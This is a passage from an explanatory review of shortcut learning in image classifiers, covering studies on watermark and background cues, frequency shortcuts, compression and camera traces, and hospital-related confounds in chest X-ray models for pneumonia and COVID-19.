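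Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They examined two accurate classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs: a deep network and a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of hand-designed local measurements. They divided each classifier's score for a label among the picture's pixels. For some horse pictures, most of the Fisher-vector classifier's score came from the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag.

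About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag made the classifier's confidence in "horse" much lower, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". They also grouped similar score maps and found that the classifier sometimes relied on the horse and rider, and sometimes on hurdles and other parts of the setting.

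The deep network relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But the researchers had padded the borders of the pictures to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding in aeroplane pictures as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. This cue is closer to the compression traces in GenImage than to a background, and the researchers missed it when they inspected the maps by eye.

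### What swapping a background can show

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service, which correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture but missed one on a beach. The service may have relied on grass, or it may have failed to make out that particular cow. Comparing the two photographs cannot show which, because the cows also differed in size, pose and lighting.

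Swapping the background leaves the object's pixels unchanged, so a change in the label has to come from something else in the picture. The cause could be the new background or the rough edges left by cutting and pasting. A good test therefore needs a control in which researchers paste the object onto a different background that is typical for that object.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this control. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish. They pasted each test object onto two backgrounds, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a random class. Pasting damages both versions similarly, so the difference in accuracy, called the "background gap", measures the effect of the class information in the background. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks in per cent.

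| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background without the object | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Both networks lose about 20 points when objects are pasted onto misleading backgrounds, but the first loses 14 of those points when the object is pasted onto any background, even one of the right class. Without the control, the whole loss would seem to come from misleading backgrounds. Across all the networks in the study, the gap was between 6 and 14 points after training on ImageNet and between about 13 and 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the two training sets. Finer labels narrowed the gap only slightly,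 and more pictures hardly changed it.

They also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy extracted more information from backgrounds but were less misled by them. Both can be true if more accurate networks also extract more information from the object, and this outweighs the information from the background when the two point to different labels.

In the last row of the table, a score above the 11% expected from random guessing may not come entirely from the background, because the covered rectangle still reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, scored about 23% on pictures with the object covered this way.

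For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier give the background's label, but this is a worst case found by searching through many backgrounds. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the other objects. They also report that about 35% of the pictures need their background, because the classifier was right about the original but wrong about the object on a random background. Some of those errors may come from damage from pasting the object or from the new background, so the share of pictures that truly need their own background is probably smaller.

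### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Researchers can test the effect of the background without editing pictures by using camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal triggers them. The background at each location stays nearly the same for months. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They fine-tuned a pretrained convolutional network on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures from odd days at the same ten locations and from all days at nine new ones. The region and the 15 animal classes were the same throughout.

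The network mislabelled 19.1% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41.0% of those from new ones. When the researchers trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping nearly halved the gap between familiar and new locations, from 21.9 points to 11.5, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

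This suggests that the wider background explains only part of the problem. Lighting, camera and angle also change between locations, and a crop still contains some vegetation around the animal. The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so Beery and colleagues think it probably doesn't account for the loss.

A new region can bring unfamiliar species as well as new backgrounds, and *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the sharpest drops in accuracy to both. *WildIng* (2026) tests a newer method on the same American pictures and on others from the African savanna, but the two collections differ in both animals and landscape, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the background.

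### CLIP and backgrounds that do not fit

CLIP still depends on backgrounds, though its much larger training collection might have reduced that dependence. *From What to How* (2025) finds it more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, with larger versions doing better. But on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP identified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and only 70.1% on land.

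Some classes can depend on the background much more than others. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that adding random noise to the background in pictures of loggerhead turtles reduced a CLIP model's accuracy from 84.6% to 30.8%, and a ResNet-50's from 96.9% to 23.1%. The researchers presented this class as an example of a strong background feature, so it is not typical.

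Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested a broader range of objects. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. It is measured against the original photographs, so it also includes any accuracy lost because the editing damaged the objects.

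The same researchers asked how often the background causes CLIP's errors on ordinary photographs. They grouped the patches of a picture by content, hid one group at a time from the network, and measured how much the match between picture and label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the groups that mattered most were mainly in the background. Only 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet were background-driven, while 46.6% were confusions between classes that look alike, such as chimpanzee and siamang.

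They also questioned CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs that other researchers designed to expose CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. Its easy set has common backgrounds and its hard set has unusual ones. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share of background-driven errors was nearly the same in both (6.2% and 7.3%). *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found further evidence using a method that separates the object from its background. For two of the CLIP models it tested, the gaps between the sets were still about 10 and 6 points. Something else, such as the animals' poses, probably explains part of the gap.

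In ordinary photographs, the background usually fits the label, so a fall of 24 points after editing can be consistent with few background-driven errors on such images. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP identified from the surrounding water. Their count may also miss close decisions in which the object mattered most but the background changed the outcome.

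Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how the loss grows with the mismatch. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes, and pasted other objects into the resulting 1,137 backgrounds. They measured the mismatch as the distance between the pasted object's label and the original object's label. A classifier has a list of weights for each label, and the distance between two labels is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

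The researchers tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Every model's accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 9 to 19 points from the closest labels to the farthest. Every picture in this comparison contained a pasted object, so pasting alone cannot explain the trend. But they got different curves when they took distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings or from CLIP's text network. "Distance" here therefore reflects how image classifiers arrange labels, which may not match what a person would find out of place.

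For some backgrounds, the trend reversed, and accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. These backgrounds were more often human settings than natural scenes. The researchers suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

Bersch and colleagues then examined the patches in one vision transformer to see whether it had missed the object or had detected it but still given another label. In some errors, many patches still favoured the correct label. Using the patches to re-rank the labels raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the pictures they had used to develop the method. But most of the decline came from pictures in which few patches favoured the object. A mismatched background can therefore both add evidence for another label and make the object harder for the network to detect. The swap test treats the use of context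 and the inability to see an object as more separate than they are.

### Diffusion models and crop photographs

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a text. It can also classify a picture. The program adds known noise ε to the picture, and the model predicts that noise once for each candidate label c. The program then chooses the label with the smallest average error ‖ε − ε̂(c)‖², where ε̂(c) is the prediction for that label. Because the error is summed over the whole picture, a large background can affect the label more than a small object does.

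*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCLIP with a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2, using pictures from 20 ImageNet classes. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Generated from the object's class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
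| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 5 to 7. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points but barely changed OpenCLIP's. Both use the same text encoder, so Fathi and colleagues attribute the difference to how each one scores a picture. That fits the error formula, though the two also differ in their image networks and training. Backgrounds generated from the class name improved the accuracy of both, perhaps because they suit the object or because the generator drew traces of the object into them.

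In farm photographs, even a tiny piece of a picture may be enough to predict the label. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks on each of eight collections of plant pictures, then tested them on squares of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each test picture. On two collections with two labels each, average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.1% (WeedCrop) and from 93.4% to 70.2% (OpenSprayer). On PlantDoc and Oxford 102 Flower, accuracy on the squares was close to random guessing.

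Uneven labels partly explain the WeedCrop result. If 90% of the pictures in a collection have the same label, a network that always gives that label scores 90%, even if it has learned nothing about backgrounds. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same number of pictures for each label. Two of the four networks then dropped to chance on WeedCrop, while the other two stayed above it. On DeepWeeds, accuracy on the squares fell from 51.7% to about chance, which is 11%. OpenSprayer was the only collection on which all four networks stayed clearly above chance.

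Some squares, especially those from the centre, also contain part of the plant. Dalal and colleagues measured what the networks can do with a small square alone, not how much the background influences the label they assign when the whole plant is visible.

### When context is good evidence

Using the background is often sensible. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use it, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. They think classifiers rely on it more than people do, though they did not test people. Their reason is that the objects in most ImageNet pictures are clear enough to recognise.

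In another invented example, the photographs are so blurred that judging by the animal alone gives the right label only 60% of the time, while judging by the background alone gives it 80% of the time. The background has the greater log-odds weight (1.39 against 0.41), so the best rule follows the background whenever the two disagree, and is right 80% of the time. If the classifier moves to a place where more cats go outdoors, using the background still helps if it is right 70% of the time there, but the classifier would do better to ignore it if it is right only 50% of the time. With clear photographs, the animal's own cues would outweigh the background in both places.

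Whether a background is good evidence can therefore depend on where the pictures come from. Each location in the camera-trap pictures had its own mix of species, so recognising the location helps to predict the animal there, but that knowledge is worthless or misleading at a new camera. The horse tag was also good evidence within PASCAL VOC, but it would be useless on photographs from sources that did not add such tags.

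*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because people routinely use image networks in new settings with considerable success. It cites a 2011 experiment in which a car classifier trained on one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another, a large loss but far from total failure. Similarly, the camera-trap network identified 81% of the animals at the old locations and still identified 59% at new ones, though a biologist who had tested it only at the old locations would have expected 81% at both.

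## Which pixel statistics can a classifier read that people overlook?

Besides visible misleading cues, such as a lawn or a photographer's tag, classifiers respond to pixel properties that people rarely notice, such as the amount of fine detail and the traces left by JPEG compression or the type of camera. Plenty of evidence shows that networks pick up this information, but much less shows that it decides the label of an ordinary photograph.

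### Spatial frequency and filters

*Spatial frequency* is the number of light-dark cycles over a given distance. In a photo of a white picket fence under a clear sky, the sky has a low spatial frequency because it brightens gradually towards the horizon, and the fence has a high one because its brightness rises and falls once for every picket. Fur, grass and camera noise also contain high frequencies. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the finest possible pattern alternates light and dark pixels and has 16 cycles.

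The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped waves. If x(h, w) is the brightness at row h and column w of a picture with height H and width W, then

F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) e^(−2πi(uw/W + vh/H)).

The size of F(u, v) is the strength of the wave whose stripes repeat u times across the picture and v times down it. To filter the picture, a researcher sets some of these values to zero and adds up the remaining waves. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves with √(u² + v²) ≤ r, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter keeps the rest, leaving faint edges and grain.

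In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so a wave with ten times as many cycles across the image has about a hundredth of the power. A picture can therefore lose most of its high frequencies and still look much the same to people. If removing them changes a classifier's label, the classifier may have been using the fine detail.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, ran this test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. They made a low-pass version with r = 11, which keeps about 37% of the waves, and another version with the same randomly chosen tenth of the waves removed from every picture. They trained a 200-layer convolutional network on each version and tested each network on all the versions. The table shows the percentage of test pictures each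 network got wrong.

| Trained on | Ordinary pictures | Low-pass pictures | Random tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass pictures | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random tenth removed | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The low-pass pictures still contain nearly all the information needed for the task, since a network trained on them has an error rate of only 7.1%. Most of the first network's 18-point loss must therefore come from what it learned on ordinary pictures. The experiment doesn't show whether that network depended on the missing detail or made errors because of the faint ripples that such filters leave around edges.

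Extra depth hardly helped, since a 92-layer network still misclassified 25.8% of the low-pass pictures. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network anything more abstract about objects, and they add that some other alteration might open a new gap.

Their results don't fully support their broader conclusion that deep networks learn surface regularities rather than high-level concepts. The network trained on ordinary pictures still labelled 77% of the low-pass pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They also judged by eye that the filtered objects remained recognisable, without measuring how well people recognised them.

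Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into low and high frequencies at r = 12 and gave a trained ResNet-18 each part separately. They show eight pictures for which the network labelled the high-frequency part correctly, though people can barely make it out, and the low-frequency part wrongly, though it looks almost identical to the original. The researchers selected these eight, so the examples don't show that such cases are common.

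The same researchers argue that this differs from memorising the training pictures. Fine detail can correlate with the label throughout a collection, including the test set, so using it raises test accuracy. They suggest that using fine detail may also help explain adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes to the pixels that change the classifier's label.

They also trained new networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on ordinary pictures. The low-frequency network scored 75% and the high-frequency network scored 10%, which is chance. The high-frequency network had never seen the strong low frequencies in the test pictures, and these may have overwhelmed what it had learned, so its score doesn't show that high frequencies are useless.

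### Labels from five per cent of the frequencies

A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a classifier to give a particular label. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for these shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then filtered every test image, whatever its class, to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most.

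Filtering the other classes as well is a useful control. If a network recognises zebras from the "zebra" frequencies but also labels filtered pictures of ships as zebras, those frequencies bias it towards that label. The table gives percentages for the filtered pictures.

| Network | Label | Pictures of this class recognised | Other pictures given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80 | 12 |
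| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54 | 19 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | Zebra | 26 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | Container ship | 18 | 6 |
| ResNet-18 with stylised pictures | Siamese cat | 98 | 55 |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 70 | 42 |

On unfiltered pictures, the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 96% of the zebras and mislabelled only 0.2% of the other pictures as zebras. Zebra photographs have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the network learned to recognise them early in training. It also confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra", an error much like the one with Khurshudov's sofa.

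AutoAugment, which randomly changes the training pictures, weakened both shortcuts. Training on stylised pictures, which makes texture unreliable, removed the zebra shortcut but created a very strong one for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape. So a frequency shortcut need not be a texture, and removing one easy cue can make a network rely on another.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also claim that shortcuts transfer between networks. Their evidence is that a vision transformer recognised 92% of container ships through a filter they had derived from the stylised ResNet-18. But that ResNet-18 recognised only 6% of the ships through the same filter, so the transformer wasn't reusing the ResNet's shortcut for this class. Siamese cats, which both networks recognised easily, support the claim better.

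The researchers then tested the networks on drawings, toys and sculptures of related objects, counting a horse as correct if the network called it a zebra. ResNet-18 did so for only 3% of the horses, which they take as a sign that it had not learned a zebra's shape. It is strange to count the other answers as errors, because a horse without stripes is not a zebra and the network had no "horse" label.

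Testing one frequency at a time is slow and can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, tried random combinations of large blocks of frequencies, kept those that gave the lowest loss for each class, and repeated the search with smaller blocks inside them. On the ten-class collection, their method found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two for the older method. The share of ox images recognised through the filter rose from 2% with the older method to 90% with theirs.

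With the faster search, the researchers examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes in about nine days rather than an estimated 354. They found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme case was "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the intact pictures and 94% of the same pictures when only about 5% of the frequencies remained. The researchers take this to mean that the shortcut had kept the network from learning much else about window screens. But their measure doesn't count false positives, and such a filter may make many pictures look like a mesh.

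Classes with these shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ordinary photographs and on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, which leave much of the texture intact. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and toys, where the texture is missing or different. A compact transformer with more shortcuts than the other networks scored 57.7% on the distorted photographs, against 48.9% for a ResNet-50 that was about equally accurate on ordinary ones. A test set of new photographs would therefore do little to reveal such a shortcut, and a network with many of them is not always fragile.

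### Slow changes in brightness

When images differ mostly in texture, the unhelpful cue may instead be low-frequency. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied microscope images of bowel tissue, photographs of fabrics and types of ground, and the task of telling AI-generated images from photographs. The classes in these tasks differ mostly in fine patterns, and the overall shape of the picture means little.

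They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to split each picture into waves, and grouped waves of similar frequency into components. They removed the lowest-frequency components from both the training and the test pictures and trained a new ResNet-50 each time. Removing the first few improved accuracy on all of these tasks, by up to 10%. On tissue, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. CIFAR-10, the comparison dataset, gained only 0.6%.

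To see what the original networks used, the researchers removed one frequency component at a time, only from the test pictures. Removing the lowest one lowered accuracy by 28% on ground types and 24% on tissue. The loss on ground types grew to 47% when they shrank the pictures from 224 to 56 pixels across, because shrinking discards fine detail. They describe the lowest frequencies as mostly shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but less informative than the fine patterns.

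This reliance also made the networks vulnerable to fog, which changes brightness gradually across the picture. Light artificial fog reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing the low frequencies restored up to 40%. Removing them also improved accuracy on everyday objects photographed in settings absent from training, such as rocks or water, by 8% in one experiment and 4% in another.

Removing low frequencies improves accuracy even on the usual test set, which is surprising because a network could in principle learn to ignore them. Şirin and colleagues argue that the network had relied on low frequencies instead of better cues. Some of the gain may also come from how they rescaled the pixel values of each filtered collection separately, which makes the remaining fine detail larger in the network's input.

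Higher frequencies can also carry spurious cues. The generated images come from GenImage, in which only the photographs are JPEG files. Compression mostly alters fine detail, so a network given images without the low frequencies might have done better partly by detecting the file format.

The low frequencies were not a shortcut in every case. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 1% on galaxies and satellite images, though it made the networks more robust to distortions. Among large pretrained networks, DINOv2's accuracy rose by 1.5% on ground types, DINOv3's stayed level at first, and CLIP's fell sharply. CLIP evidently relied on the low frequencies, but the study counts them as a shortcut only if removing them improves results, which did not happen with CLIP.

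### What a network records about the camera

Frequency filters change the picture, so they cannot easily show what a network does with traces that are already there. A network can *encode* a trace, so that someone can recover it from the network's output, without *using* it for the task. It can also use the trace too slightly to change any label. Ramos and colleagues have evidence on all these points from 47 pretrained image networks: 24 trained with captions, 11 with ImageNet labels and 12 without labels.

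They left each network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, the list of numbers it computes from a picture. For each possible answer, the linear classifier multiplies every number by a weight and adds the results, then picks the answer with the highest sum. It is too simple to analyse pixels itself, so if it succeeds, the network's output must already contain the trace in an easily readable form.

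To test compression, researchers saved each picture with one of six JPEG settings, combining three quality levels with two ways of storing colour. All six were mild enough that people would struggle to tell them apart. Using features from the best caption-trained networks, a linear classifier identified the setting about 80% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. It also identified the amount of sharpening and the resizing setting over 80% of the time, where chance is 33%. Networks trained without labels encoded the least of this information. ConvNeXt, a family of networks trained on ImageNet labels, also encoded a lot of it, although those labels don't refer to compression.

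Testing whether a classifier can recognise the camera takes more care, because people photograph different things with different cameras. A classifier that recognises weddings might seem to recognise expensive cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera records, accepting at most ten per photographer per month, and put different photographers in the training and test sets. They also covered the central 90% of each picture, which reduced the networks' accuracy on ImageNet objects almost to chance.

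The linear classifier could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time using only the remaining border with most caption-trained networks, against 50% by chance. Accuracy was lower with SigLIP, another family of caption-trained networks. It was higher when the whole picture was visible, so subject and camera seem to be related. The border may also contain some sky or indoor light, and phone owners may edit their pictures differently, so the 70% may not come entirely from the camera's hardware.

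### When compression agrees with the label

Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to find out whether these traces affect object labels. The classifier compares the network's output for a test picture with its output for every training picture, then labels the test picture by a vote among the ten most similar training pictures. The researchers controlled the compression of the training pictures separately for each test picture.

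In the "agree" condition, training pictures of the same object had the same compression as the test picture, and training pictures of other objects had a different one. In the "disagree" condition, the pictures of the wrong objects shared the test picture's compression. In the first of three comparison conditions, every picture had the same compression; in the second, every training picture differed from the test picture in the same way; and in the third, each training picture had a randomly chosen compression.

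As an invented example, suppose that two pictures have a similarity of 0.5, plus 0.2 if they show the same kind of object and 0.1 if they have the same compression. If all the pictures have the same compression, training pictures of the right object score 0.8 and the others score 0.6, a lead of 0.2. The lead grows to 0.3 if only the pictures of the right object share the test picture's compression, and shrinks to 0.1 if only the pictures of other objects do. Similarities also vary from picture to picture, so a smaller lead lets more pictures of the wrong object into the ten most similar. If all the training pictures differ from the test picture in compression, they all lose the same 0.1 and the ranking stays the same.

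For one test picture and a caption-trained ConvNeXt, four of the ten nearest neighbours showed the right object when all pictures were compressed equally, eight when compression agreed with the label and two when it disagreed. Across the whole test, caption-trained networks were affected most and networks trained without labels least. Compression mattered more than sharpening or resizing. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the training pictures differed from the test picture in the same way, or when compression was random. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses every test picture and measures the drop in accuracy, would therefore miss most of the effect.

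The agree and disagree conditions are extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, because they made a training set to suit each test picture. A nearest-neighbour classifier also can't ignore part of the network's output. A classifier trained on that output could learn to give the compression trace little weight if the trace didn't predict the label in its training pictures. So the experiment shows that compression *can* change a label, and how, but not how often this happens in a normal classifier.

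Camera type had a similar effect on image search. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. The task was to use one photograph of a pair to find the other in a collection, which should be easy because the two are nearly identical.

Each query photograph had a partner that showed the same subject but came from the other type of camera. When all the other photographs came from the partner's type of camera, some networks found the partner almost every time. Every network did worse when the others came from the query's type of camera, and success fell below 85% for at least one, though for many the difference was small. In this condition, a photograph of a different subject could rank above the partner. Because the pairs hold the subject constant, they give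 stronger evidence than the Flickr photographs that the camera has an effect.

Augmentation may explain why networks trained without labels are less sensitive to fine traces of image processing. Their training usually includes strong random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, and rewards the network for giving similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. These changes make the traces unreliable, so recording them does little to improve the network's performance in training. Training with captions, by contrast, typically leaves pictures almost unaltered.

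Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-type network with and without these augmentations, both from scratch and starting from a trained version. Augmentation greatly reduced how well a linear classifier could detect how an image had been processed, and how much the processing affected object labels. Its effect on camera traces was weaker and less consistent. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP is trained without heavy augmentation and still encodes less of this information than other caption-trained networks.

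### Naming the collection and detecting generated images

If pictures contain traces of how people took and processed them, a classifier might be able to tell which collection a picture belongs to. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed testing this in 2011, under the name "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three large and varied collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of pictures it had not trained on, compared with 33% for guessing. Memorising the training pictures can't explain this result, so the collections must differ in some regular way.

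The accuracy alone does not show what that difference is. One collection may contain more landscapes or more product photographs, or its curators may have resized and compressed the files differently. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) criticises treating high accuracy on this test as direct evidence of a difference in content. The criticism seems right, given how easily some networks pick up compression and resizing. Researchers have also used the test on licence plates and on 15 collections of brain scans, where the same question arises. Such traces help a network name the source of an image, but they help it name objects only if they go with the objects.

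Detectors of AI-generated images are in that position when they train on GenImage, where file format correlates with the label. The compression tests showed that these detectors encode and use the trace, and that it can change their answer.

Image size could become a shortcut in the same way. Generators often produce pictures of a few fixed sizes, while photographs come in many. If a developer resizes them all to fit the network, the two groups will have been resized by different amounts. Many of the 47 networks encoded the amount of resizing well enough for a linear classifier to identify it.

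Some recent detectors of generated images use the outputs of caption-trained networks without training those networks further. Ramos and colleagues presume that these detectors work for the same reason that camera and compression traces are recoverable. Sensitivity to faint traces helps a detector because a generator may leave faint traces of its own. But a high score can be evidence that the detector has found the generator's traces, rather than differences between the files, only if the real and generated images have the same format, compression and range of sizes.

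## What happens when such cues are present in medical images?

In GenImage, the file format correlates with the label, and detectors learn the format. Medical image collections often have a similar flaw, because hospitals with sicker patients also have their own scanners, markers and ways of storing images. The results are easier to check in medicine, though, because a laboratory test, a biopsy or the patient's record can often establish the true label without anyone having to interpret the image.

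Medical studies usually report the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia, using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the AUC on images not in the training set.

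| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test, but within either hospital it was no better than a network trained there alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing patients at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH, so knowing the hospital was nearly enough to score well on the mixed test.

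A program could predict pneumonia from the hospital alone by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from NIH. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the program ranks them correctly 73% of the time. In another 25% of draws, both come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half correct. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

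A network can easily learn which hospital an X-ray came from. Researchers trained one that correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

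A pneumonia classifier may be able to recognise the hospital without using it to make predictions. To test whether it does, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the score at the original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

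In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, although the margin is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there. But the shortcut made the score of 0.931 a poor guide to how well the network would perform at another hospital.

The problem can also occur when all the images come from one hospital. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

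### COVID-19 and surgical ink

Several early detectors of COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this flaw. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their negative images came from NIH, and their positive ones came from a public repository of 408 X-rays, whose curators had cropped most of them from scientific publications.

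They also trained a detector on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. They then tested each detector on new images from its own collection and from the other. Between the two tests, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one detector and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other, so the detectors lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

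A drop like this could have a cause other than a shortcut. The published X-rays might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler networks had the same problem.

The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log-odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's more.

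One pair of X-rays can't show how much markers matter on average. In a second experiment, a generative network altered negative X-rays to look positive. It often changed the markers and the edges of the picture, but it also changed the lungs in the way a radiologist would expect, which suggests that the detectors had learned something about the disease too.

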